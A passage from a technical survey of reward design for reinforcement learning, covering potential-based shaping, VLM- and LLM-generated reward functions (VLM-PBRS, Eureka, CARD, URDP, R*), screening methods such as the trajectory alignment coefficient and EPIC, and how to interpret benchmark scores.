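If the agent doesn't reach the goal before this happens, the guidance disappears. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* leaves the terminal potential non-zero to get a stronger effect on learning, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

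### Learning a potential from images

An inaccurate potential cannot change the best policy, so a designer can risk using an inexpensive, unreliable model to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested this idea with a method called VLM-PBRS.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance while the program saves camera images. Every 4,000 steps, the program then draws 20 random pairs of saved images and shows each pair to a VLM with a one-sentence goal, such as "Open a drawer." In a single prompt, the VLM describes what the images have in common, compares them with respect to the goal, and answers 0 for the first image, 1 for the second or −1 for no difference. A small network r learns to score images from these labels using the Bradley–Terry model. The potential is

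Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), or 0 in a terminal state

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal pays 1, so the factor of 0.9 keeps that step's total reward positive even if the network gives the previous state the highest possible score. After each round of labelling, the program recalculates the shaping rewards in the agent's stored experience with the updated network.

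Müller and Kudenko used four robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many distracting objects. The VLMs were a 16-billion-parameter Ovis2 for MetaWorld and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for the kitchen, both small enough to run on one graphics card. They did five training runs per condition and evaluated the policies by discounted return under the sparse reward, so policies got no credit for behaviour that only looked good to the VLM.

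To measure the labels' accuracy, they took 100 images per task from expert demonstrations and asked the VLM about all 10,000 ordered pairs. The correct answer was the image with the object closer to its target position or, if those distances were equal, the one with the gripper closer to the object. Always choosing the first image, or always the second, would be right 49.5% of the time, because 100 of the pairs compare an image with itself and have no correct answer.

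The main comparison was with *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trains the same kind of network on VLM preferences but uses its output directly as the reward. RL-VLM-F was designed for tasks without a reward, and it queries the VLM twice, first for a free-form comparison and then for a label. Müller and Kudenko added the sparse reward to the network's output and used the same single prompt as in their own method. The comparison therefore tests the use of the output as a potential more than it tests RL-VLM-F at its best.

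| Task | Label accuracy | Labels choosing the second image | Effect of using the network directly as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 81% | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 94% | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 93% | Fell below the sparse reward |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 89% | Fell below the sparse reward |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | 40% | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
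| Turn a stove knob | 70.2% | 41% | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | 56% | Interfered with learning |

VLM-PBRS improved on the sparse reward in all seven tasks, but only slightly on the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than chance. On the button task, agents trained with VLM-PBRS also learned faster than agents trained with a human-designed dense reward. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen than in MetaWorld, even though the kitchen labels were more accurate.

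Label accuracy does not predict whether using the network's score directly as the reward will harm learning. The network interfered with learning on the stove knob task, where the labels were 70.2% accurate, but helped on the window task, where they were 54.7% accurate. A few errors may be enough to cause harm if they give a high score to a state where the agent can stay. When the score is the reward, the agent collects it at every step it stays there, whereas when the score is a potential, the agent gains reward on entering the state and later loses it.

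Ovis2's strong bias towards the second image explains why nearly random labels can still be useful. The program orders each pair at random, so the bias favours each image about equally often. Müller and Kudenko argue that it mostly narrows the range of the learned scores and leaves their order intact. A narrower range weakens the bonus but does not point the agent in the wrong direction.

### What happens when every label is wrong

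Müller and Kudenko then replaced the VLM on the door task with an oracle, a program that computes the correct preference from the simulator and flips it with a chosen probability. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, the potential encouraged the agent to avoid progress, and early learning tended to be worse than with the sparse reward alone. Even when every label was wrong, the agents still learned the task and eventually outperformed those trained on the sparse reward.

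That last result cannot come from useful advice. Müller and Kudenko suggest that following any potential, even a misleading one, makes the agent explore more. The sparse-reward agents also stored up to a million steps of past experience, against 200,000 for VLM-PBRS, so the bonus was not the only difference between the conditions. Some of the improvement over the sparse reward may therefore have little to do with the information the VLM provides. A potential trained on random labels would be a better baseline for measuring the VLM's contribution.

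Some agents also solve the door task by chance with only the sparse reward. A misleading potential could do much more harm on DoorKey-8×8, where early successes are rare. The best policy would be the same, but the agent might not find it before training ends.

### Potentials from text and code

A potential can also be reused across tasks, since each task's own reward still determines the goal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, built potentials that contain general knowledge of an environment. They first recorded an agent exploring without a task, then gave a language model written descriptions of the recordings. They tested three ways to turn its output into Φ:

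- In the code version, the model writes a function that scores states and revises it over 20 rounds, using the function's outputs on recorded data as feedback.
- In the preference version, the model compares five-step sequences, and a network learns to score states from its choices.
- In the goal version, the model suggests goals for each recorded sequence. During training, the program retrieves suggestions from similar situations and uses the closest match between a goal and the agent's current behaviour as the potential.

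They tested the potentials with PPO on MiniGrid navigation tasks in maps of size 20 to 30, averaging over five runs. With each of the three potentials, agents generally learned faster than with four exploration methods, including random network distillation. They still learned faster when the target was a key or a purple object, neither of which had been a target in the recordings. The same was true when the task was to visit two objects in order or to pick objects up, although the code version was less stable there.

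The code version also depended most on the strength of the language model. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 hurt the code version more than the other two, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could not write valid code. Llama 2's preferences and goals worked only slightly worse than those from the GPT models. In Crafter, a survival game with image observations, the code version could not be used, but the other two outperformed the exploration methods on most tasks.

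Unlike VLM-PBRS, this approach needs no model queries during training, but someone has to supply a program that describes the environment in words. Its potentials also cannot adapt when the agent reaches situations unlike those in the recordings. Zhang, Li and colleagues warn that a bad potential can slow learning, so reusing a potential on a new task still requires comparing the shaped agent with an unshaped one.

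### Converting or fading an existing bonus

A designer who already has a working bonus can convert it into potential form. The simplest method that Forbes and colleagues propose gives the agent the bonus as usual, then subtracts all of it on the last step of the episode, adjusted for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 received 20 steps before the end requires a deduction of 0.2 / 0.99²⁰, or about 0.24. If the agent receives the same bonus 600 steps before the end, the deduction is about 83. The bonus may depend on anything that has happened so far, but not on the agent's future actions. A reward program that runs step by step meets this condition automatically.

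Another version subtracts each bonus a fixed number of steps after giving it. Both methods can also centre the bonus by subtracting its running average, which keeps ordinary steps from looking good and final steps from looking bad.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on DoorKey-8×8 with an exploration bonus of α/n, where n counts visits to the current square within the episode. With the plain bonus, an agent can increase its return by waiting. At α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, staying on a square for a second visit gives a bonus of 0.0125, while delaying a goal reward of 1 by one step reduces its discounted value by at most 0.005.

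| Bonus | Training steps, α = 0.02 | Steps per episode | Training steps, α = 0.025 | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | – | Never learned | – |
| Plain | 2.88 million | 60.5 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at end, centred | 1.67 million | 51.8 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid at end | Never learned | – | Never learned | – |
| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.50 million | 37.1 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
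| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.17 million | 37.6 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 1 step, centred | 2.62 million | 36.3 | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| Repaid after 1 step | Never learned | – | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

Agents with the plain bonus reached the goal but took longer than necessary. Subtracting the bonus ten steps after it was given removed most of the delay and also sped up training. Converting the bonus this way preserved the best policy in all 12 converted conditions, but agents in three of them did not learn within 10 million steps. If the bonus is subtracted too late, early training is full of large penalties at the end of failed episodes. Subtracting it after one step cancels most of it almost immediately. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, even the agent without a bonus learned, after 2.95 million steps, so the benefit of a bonus also depends on the other training settings.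 Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel processes, which is little evidence of how much a fresh training run would differ.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a conversion that learns a potential from an arbitrary bonus, but later work proved that it preserves the best first action of an episode and not necessarily the best later ones. That work also introduced PIES, which, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), shrinks the bonus to zero during training. PIES is easy to add to any generated reward, but its results depend on when the bonus fades. Until the bonus is gone, the best policy under the total reward can differ from the task's, so a late fade leaves the agent little time to unlearn bad habits. Afterward, the agent has only the sparse reward to learn from, so the original problem returns if the agent isn't yet succeeding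 regularly.

### Why most reward code has no such guarantee

Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards are not in potential form. The programs do not apply the discount correction, and some penalize standing still. Eureka and Text2Reward likewise prompt the model for a reward, and typical answers reward closeness to a target at every step.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason for relaxing the guarantee. In complex environments the true potentials are unknown, so methods settle for signals that are easier to learn from. But the theorem allows any bounded Φ, however inaccurate. The difficulty is in finding a potential that helps, and a language model can at least propose one. In MiniGrid, the prompt could ask for a function that scores the current state, and a fixed wrapper could do the rest:

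```python
def shaped_reward(reward, info, done, state, gamma=0.99):
    phi = 0.0 if done else potential(info)   # written by the model
    total = reward + gamma * phi - state.get("phi", 0.0)
    state["phi"] = phi
    return total, state
```

Here `done` is true when the agent finishes or runs out of time, and the starting state has a potential of zero. The wrapper suits milestones such as holding the key. It cannot add a lasting preference for smooth or energy-saving movement if the task's reward ignores these qualities, because that would require changing the best policy, which a potential cannot do.

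When a bonus is meant only as guidance, the harm from not using the potential-based form depends on how often the agent receives the bonus. A one-time bonus can make a detour worthwhile, but the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. A bonus at every step is more dangerous. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key is worth up to 1 over a long episode, as much as reaching the goal, and the agent stops receiving it when it finishes the task. Wang and colleagues warn that such bonuses can favour longer episodes for this reason.

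An advantage of plain bonuses is that the agent keeps them, so even failed episodes have different returns and the critic does not learn to cancel the signal. The human-designed bonuses that solved DoorKey-8×8 were also plain bonuses.

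## Screening candidate rewards before training

When a language model generates several candidate reward functions, the only complete test of each is to train an agent on it, which is slow. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports average training times on one graphics card ranging from half an hour for MetaWorld tasks to 4.1 hours for a ManiSkill2 task in which a two-armed robot pushes a chair. Testing 16 candidates once each on the chair task would take about 66 hours.

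Checking a candidate reward on recorded episodes, or trajectories, takes much less computation than training with it. If a designer has saved 100 episodes of 200 steps, a program can calculate the rewards the candidate would have given in all of them with 20,000 calls to a short function, which takes seconds. Training on the chair task takes 2 million simulator steps as well as the updates to the policy. The saved episodes must include every variable that the reward code uses. The designer can then reject faulty candidates before training and train only with the rest.

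### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's judgement. Someone who knows the task looks at pairs of trajectories and picks the better one in each. A program then adds up the discounted reward that the candidate gives to each trajectory and checks whether the preferred one has the higher return. If P pairs agree, Q pairs disagree and there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is

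(P − Q) / (P + Q)

A candidate reward's agreement score ranges from −1, when the reward reverses every preference, to 1, when it matches them all. A candidate that agrees with 8 of 10 pairs scores (2 × 8 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. A random ordering would score about 0.

Sparse rewards produce many ties, because all failed episodes typically have a return of zero. The full formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

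(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement. Suppose a sparse reward orders 2 of 10 pairs correctly and ties the other 8, while the person has a preference in every pair. The reward scores only 2 / √(10 × 2), or about 0.45, even though it orders no pair incorrectly. A function that always returns zero can pass a sandbox check, but it ties every pair and gives 0/0, so the program has to reject it separately.

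The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, which can hide a serious one. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward gives a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The reward orders the other five pairs among these four cases correctly, so it scores (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A designer who sets a minimum score should also check which pairs the reward orders differently from people.

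If both trajectories in each pair start from the same state and the potential is zero at the end, potential-based shaping changes both returns by the same amount and so leaves the coefficient unchanged. Equivalent rewards therefore get the same score, but the coefficient cannot help a designer choose a potential, because every potential gets the same score as the task's own reward.

The result also depends on the trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting clearly different behaviours, for instance from partly trained agents, because a narrow sample can miss faults in behaviours it leaves out. They tested the effect of sample size with 54 reward functions in a small grid world, comparing scores from small samples with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Other tasks may need more data. *Automated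 Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the coefficient to filter racing rewards, and reports that the filter became reliable only above a certain number of preferences and that 10 per round were probably too few.

### Two user studies

In the same paper, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. The task, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 4×4 grid with food and water in the corners. The agent should avoid hunger for as much of the time as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners saw pairs of reward functions and tried to pick the one in each pair that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Each practitioner worked under three conditions.

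| Information shown with the reward functions | Better reward chosen | Self-rated workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The "expert" ranking came from the task score, the number of steps without hunger. Muslimani and colleagues used the same score to decide which reward in each pair was better, after training agents on both. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the preferences behind it are correct, but not how well it works with inconsistent human judgements. The rewards in each pair also tended to differ greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, against about 30 to 52 for the better one. A screen that detects such failures is useful, but it may not pick the best of several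 good candidates.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task, adjusting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had labelled 148 pairs of video clips by hand. All eleven participants saw the returns that their weights gave to the clips, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not.

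The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it is based on very few people. The group without the coefficient had five members, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Those figures are possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also trained networks to maximise a smooth version of it. For each pair, the smooth version uses tanh(αΔG), where ΔG is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other's. As α grows, this approaches 1 when the reward agrees with the preference and −1 when it disagrees. Because tanh stays within that range, a mislabelled pair can do only limited damage, whereas the usual Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards matched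 or outperformed those trained with the usual loss.

### Checking revisions against earlier episodes

CARD, a method from Sun and colleagues, needs no human preferences because it uses success and failure as labels. GPT-4 writes one reward function, an agent trains on it, and the program saves 100 episodes. GPT-4 then revises the function using data from training. Before training on the revision, the program recalculates the rewards in the saved episodes and checks whether successful episodes earn more than failed ones. If they do in more than 80% of comparisons, a new agent trains on the revision. Otherwise, the program skips training and sends GPT-4 the result, along with one successful and one failed episode.

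The check compares the average reward per step because successful episodes often end early, so a long failure can collect a higher total by lasting longer. A failure can still have the higher average, as in a published example on lifting a cube. GPT-4's first revision of the reward gave a successful episode of 104 steps an average of −1.64 and a failed episode of 200 steps −0.17. GPT-4 then multiplied the lifting reward by five and halved the penalties for distance and large actions. The second revision also failed the check, with −0.82 for the success and −0.08 for the failure, which kept collecting a bonus for holding the cube.

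The second revision may have been better than the check suggests. It is identical to the function that Sun and colleagues publish as CARD's result for this task after two rounds. In their main experiments, also with two rounds, CARD matched or outperformed Eureka, Text2Reward and a template method on all 12 robot tasks. A strict check can reject a usable reward because a clumsy successful attempt can earn less than a tidy failed one, even if succeeding quickly earns the most.

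CARD also matched or nearly matched expert-written rewards, or did better, on 10 of the 12 tasks. It is less clear how much the check contributed. The first round always includes training, so with two rounds the check can save at most one training run per task, and the final revision is not checked. This matters because further revision can make performance considerably worse, as a third round did on two of nine tasks. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (units of text) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, but mostly because it requests one program at a time instead of 16.

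The check may be more valuable as feedback to the LLM than as a filter. On a door-unlocking task, GPT-4's first revision of the reward did not help. When told that successful episodes should earn more than failed ones, GPT-4 added a large reward for completion, and the success rate rose sharply. Sun and colleagues removed this type of feedback on three tasks, and performance fell on all of them.

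CARD can make these comparisons only if some saved episodes succeed. Agents trained without reward shaping on DoorKey-8×8 succeed 2.3% of the time, so 100 of their episodes would include about two successes on average, and about 10% of such sets would include none. On harder tasks, a designer would need demonstrations or another source of successful episodes.

### Reviewing the code before training

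A second language-model call can review a reward function before the agent runs any episodes. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for Minecraft, a game in which players explore and gather materials. GPT-4 explains its design in comments before writing the code. Another GPT-4 prompt, the critic, checks that the code has no syntax errors, matches the comments, meets the stated requirements and accounts for the game's rules. If the critic finds a fault, GPT-4 revises the code, with up to three reviews.

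Such a review can catch errors that produce no error message. For example, a penalty for "magma" never applies if the block's name in the game is "lava", and the DoorKey bonus fails if the event text does not contain "opened door". Li and colleagues also use only the signs of GPT-4's output, to keep it from choosing badly scaled rewards. The part for final success or serious failure becomes 1, 0 or −1, and the part for intermediate progress 0.1, 0 or −0.1.

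They tested the critic on a search for diamonds underground, where lava often kills the agent. The agents started from a policy trained to imitate recorded play. In some conditions, they also prompted GPT-4 to act as a "trajectory analyser", examining failed episodes after training and suggesting changes to the reward.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% |
| Sparse reward | 0.5% |
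| Generated reward | 35.1% |
| Generated reward with critic | 40.5% |
| Generated reward with analyser | 43.1% |
| Generated reward with critic and analyser | 45.2% |

Without the critic or the analyser, the generated reward left the agent slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. The critic added 5.4 points on its own but only 2.1 when the analyser was also used, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The two probably fix some of the same mistakes, but the critic fixes them before a training run is wasted.

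### Dropping duplicates and tuning weights

Language models often write the same reward more than once. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, URDP, that removes the copies before training. A language model writes 16 reward functions per round, and a program compares their wording and meaning and keeps one from each group of near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues give an example from Eureka, which produced two programs for a four-legged robot that differed in little more than the names `forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`. Both scored 2.012, so the second training run was redundant.

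URDP also gives each component of a reward an uncertainty score, which is roughly 1 minus the share of the 16 functions that contain a match, so a component found in 12 of them scores about 0.25. URDP assumes that a model gives consistent answers when it understands a task well, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness because all the samples can share a misunderstanding of the interface. URDP keeps unusual components and allows more training runs for functions that contain them, because they may be useful new ideas. On a task in which a robot hand rotates an object, removing one such component, a penalty on spinning speed, lowered performance.

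The language model chooses the components, and a separate program sets their weights by Bayesian optimisation. After each training run, this program fits a statistical model that predicts the score for untested weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the weights θ with the highest expected improvement,

EI(θ) = E[max(0, f(θ) − y*)]

where f(θ) is the predicted score and y* is the best score so far. An uncertain prediction can be worth testing even if its average is mediocre, because it has a better chance of beating y*. URDP multiplies EI by a factor that favours weights near the best ones found so far, most strongly for components with high uncertainty scores. With its changes to the standard method, URDP needed about 80% as many training runs on the Isaac Gym robot tasks.

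Yang and colleagues separate the two jobs because language models are poor at tuning numbers. In one Eureka run on a humanoid robot, the model changed only the weights over two revisions, and the score fell from 2.27 to 0.41 and then to 0.03. The table compares URDP with Eureka on 35 tasks. It lists the number of training runs each method needed to reach its own best result, but the performance figures come from equal numbers of runs.

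| Benchmark | Runs, Eureka | Runs, URDP | Human reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym (9 tasks) | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Two-handed manipulation (20 tasks) | 80.1 | 57.8 | 45.9% | 46.6% | 67.5% |
| ManiSkill2 (6 tasks) | 98.7 | 32.3 | 43.4% | 44.9% | 79.2% |

Yang and colleagues report that URDP needed 52.4% as many runs as Eureka, an average that weights the three benchmarks equally. Weighting by the number of tasks gives 61%. The Isaac Gym scores are scaled so that 0 is the result of training on the task score and 1 is the result of training on a human-designed reward. The paper reports a gain of 132% on Isaac Gym, but the averages give 113%.

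Only part of this improvement comes from screening, which seems to explain much of the reduction in training runs. Much of the improvement in performance seems to come from tuning the weights, and every new set of weights still needs a training run. When Yang and colleagues removed the uncertainty scores and duplicate filter, URDP needed more runs to reach similar performance. When the language model set the weights instead of the optimiser, URDP performed worse with the same number of runs.

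### Distances between reward functions

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) introduced EPIC, a widely used reward distance. EPIC converts both functions to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between their values over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

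Screening with EPIC requires a reference reward that is already correct. A sparse reward can serve as the reference if it describes the goal properly, but a candidate's EPIC distance from it does not show whether the candidate will help the agent learn. Adding a potential-based bonus to the reference keeps the distance at zero even if the bonus slows learning, while a helpful one-time bonus for picking up a key can increase it. If people judge success by watching whole episodes, there may be no step-by-step reward to use as the reference.

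EPIC also needs broad coverage of the environment. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), calculating the exact standard form requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments. Larger ones need approximations from samples. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, so even a small exact distance does not guarantee a correspondingly small loss when an agent optimises one reward in place of the other.

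### Exploits missing from the stored episodes

A reward can rank every stored episode correctly and still favour behaviour that none of them contains. Suppose the DoorKey program lacks its flag for opening the door, and agents in the stored episodes wander without the key, pick it up, open the door once or reach the goal. The program ranks these outcomes correctly and gets a coefficient of 1, but it gives more reward for repeatedly reopening the door than for reaching the goal.

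Code review can miss the same kind of fault. In Li and colleagues' diamond search, the critic reviewed one reward function that still rewarded the agent for moving back and forth, and the analyser found the problem only after training. A later version penalised the agent for having lava in view, so the agent learned to look up or down, which kept lava out of view but stopped it from exploring. Capping the progress reward at 0.1 per step did not prevent this, because the total over a long episode can still far exceed the reward of 1 for success.

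A reward can also rank every success above every failure and still be hard to learn from. DoorKey's sparse reward ranks them correctly, so it would pass CARD's check perfectly, but agents trained on it rarely solve the 8×8 version.

More varied episodes make exploits easier to catch. CARD adds episodes from each new training run, so if an agent exploits one reward, the next revision has to rank that behaviour below success. A designer can also script episodes of possible exploits. An episode of opening and closing the door for 100 steps would have exposed the missing flag, but the designer would have had to think of that exploit before the agent found it.

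## Searching by training: generate, train, score and revise

Screening can reject a faulty reward, but only training shows whether an agent learns the task from it. Many design methods therefore repeat a loop in which a language model writes several candidate rewards, an agent trains on each, a program compares the trained policies by their task scores, and the model revises the reward that scored best. Ma and colleagues established this loop with Eureka in 2023. Later systems mostly keep the loop but change how they store, revise and choose rewards.

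### Eureka's algorithm

The search for one environment works as follows:

1. Give GPT-4 the task description and the environment code, and sample 16 reward programs independently.
2. Train one policy with PPO on each program that runs.
3. Compute the task score of each policy.
4. Pick the program with the highest score in this round. If it also beats every earlier round, store it as the result so far.
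5. Summarise how the round's best program behaved during training, and put the program and the summary in the next prompt.
6. Sample 16 revisions and return to step 2, stopping after five rounds.

One search takes up to 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues repeat the search five times from scratch, because different initial programs can lead to different final ones, and keep the best reward. This takes up to 400 training runs per environment. They then train five more times with that reward to get the final score.

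This many training runs are practical only in a fast simulator. Isaac Gym simulates many copies of a robot at once on a graphics card, and one search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 cards. 400 runs on one card would take 68 days at the 4.1 hours per run that Sun and colleagues report for their chair-pushing task.

Each candidate gets only one training run, so a mediocre reward can win by luck, and the winning score tends to be too high. The five final runs partly correct for this. All candidates also get the same amount of training, even if they do poorly early on. ORSO changes this equal allocation.

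Ma and colleagues tested whether revising programs works better than sampling more of them. They compared two rounds of the loop with a single round of 32 first attempts, using the same number of training runs for each. The two rounds produced better rewards on both of their benchmarks.

### What the component summary adds

A task score measures how well a policy did but does not show which part of the reward to change, so Eureka requires its reward programs to return their components by name. During training, a script records the value of each component and the task score at regular intervals. The next prompt lists these values with the maximum, mean and minimum of each.

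Suppose a DoorKey reward has two components, `key` and `door`. Over a training run, the average key bonus per episode rises from 0.02 to 0.19, while the door bonus and the success rate both stay at zero. The language model could not tell from the success rate alone which component to change. The component values show that the agent has learned to fetch the key and that the problem is at the door. They don't show whether the agent never opens the door or the code checks for the wrong event text.

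The prompt also gives rules for interpreting the numbers. If a component hardly changes, the agent is failing to optimise it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it. If the success rate stays near zero, the model must rewrite the whole function, which in the DoorKey example would discard a key bonus that works.

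The summary also helps because it records how each term affected this particular training run, and a reward's effect depends on the PPO settings.

When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score at each checkpoint, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger for robots with many joints and sensors, whose rewards have to combine more variables.

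### Results with GPT-4 in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 with two robot hands. They report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded the expert-written ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the other 20, or 24 of 29 in total.

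In this comparison, the expert rewards benefited from PPO settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned together with them. Eureka could choose among 400 candidates using the same score that decided the final result, while each expert reward was a single fixed function. The size of Eureka's lead also depends on the setup. When Yang and colleagues reran Eureka for their URDP study, its rewards barely beat the expert rewards on the two-handed tasks.

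Ma and colleagues calculated Eureka's rewards and the experts' rewards on the same training data and found mostly weak correlations between them, especially on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, yet Eureka's reward produced a much better policy than the expert's. Rejecting candidates that differed too much from an expert reward would have removed some of the best ones.

Expert rewards were still useful as a starting point. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced the first round's output with the expert reward and let GPT-4 revise it. The revised rewards beat both the expert rewards and ordinary Eureka on every one of these tasks, even where the expert reward was poor. They suggest that people often know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

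Eureka also designed a reward for a new task, spinning a pen with a simulated hand. The agent first trained to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It learned to spin the pen many times in a row. Agents that skipped either stage could not complete one cycle, so the result depended on the order of training as well as on the reward.

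### What the human-normalised score hides

Isaac Gym's task scores use different units, such as forward speed for a running robot and consecutive successful rotations for a hand. Ma and colleagues put them on a common scale:

(Method − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each term is the task score after training on that kind of reward. Sparse means training on the task score itself. A result of 1 means the reward performed as well as the expert reward.

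If the expert reward is hardly better than the sparse one, the denominator, which is the difference between their results, is small and the score can be very large. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Franka Cabinet, a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, agents succeeded 4% of the time with the sparse reward and 11% with the expert one. A method that succeeds 79% of the time therefore scores (0.79 − 0.04) / (0.11 − 0.04), or about 10.7.

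On other tasks, the normalized score can barely exceed 1. In Anymal, a four-legged robot follows velocity commands, and its raw score is minus the tracking error. The baselines are −2.05 and −0.03, so a perfect policy would have a normalized score of only 2.05 / 2.02, or 1.01. In an average over seven tasks, the cabinet task can therefore contribute more than the other six combined.

The baselines also vary between studies. A policy that opens the cabinet 40% of the time scores 5.1 with Gao and colleagues' baselines and 3.3 with those in *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where sparse rewards led to 0% success and expert rewards to 12.3%.

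To keep outliers from dominating, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before calculating the 52%. The lower limit can hide failures, because a reward that produced a much worse agent than the sparse reward did would still score 0. Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues average the scores without any limit, so the cabinet strongly influences their results.

### Keeping good rewards between rounds

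Eureka stores the best reward program from all rounds for its final output, but its prompt contains only the best program from the latest round. Chang and colleagues point out that if the third round produces worse rewards than the second, the fourth round revises the third round's best program, and the search no longer uses the better one from the second round.

The R²E system keeps the five best rewards found so far and uses them in three kinds of prompt: an exploratory prompt for terms unlike those in two stored rewards, a cautious prompt for small corrections to the best reward, and a prompt for combining two rewards. Each round has 16 candidates, and the share from the exploratory prompt shrinks as the search goes on.

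*REvolve* (2024) replaced Eureka's single current reward with a population of rewards. GPT-4 changes the population by editing one reward (mutation) or combining several (crossover). REvolve normally ranks rewards by people's preferences between the resulting behaviours, but the automated comparisons below use a version that ranks them by task score.

### R*: evolving the structure and fitting the parameters

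*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an independent comparison of these methods, found that later rounds of revision bring smaller and smaller gains. Its explanation is that most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Language models adjust weights poorly, as the falling humanoid scores in the URDP study showed.

R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses separate procedures for the structure and the parameters of a reward function. It keeps a population of reward functions built from modules. A language model mutates the functions, and a crossover step moves whole modules between them, so one function can combine a good grasping term with a good lifting term from another.

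To set the reward's parameters, R* has the language model write several critic functions. Each critic is a program that compares two short segments of recorded behaviour and picks the better one. R* collects the labels on which enough critics agree and uses preference learning to fit the parameters to them.

For example, suppose one segment earns 8 points for approaching a cube and 2 for lifting it, while another earns 9 for approaching and none for lifting. The critics prefer the segment with the lift. If the weights are 1 for approaching and 0.2 for lifting, the segments score 8.4 and 9, so the reward ranks them in the wrong order. Any lifting weight above 0.5 corrects the order. Unlike URDP's optimiser, fitting weights this way needs no extra policy training, but a training run is still needed to show whether the fitted reward helps the agent.

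R* requires at least three of five critics to agree on a label. This rule removes doubtful labels only if critics can declare a tie, because at least three would always agree if they could only choose one segment or the other. The critics may also share mistakes, since the same kind of model writes them all. On eight tasks from Isaac Gym and the two-handed benchmark, agents trained on R*'s rewards learned faster and reached higher final success than agents trained on Eureka's.

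### RF-Agent: searching a tree of rewards

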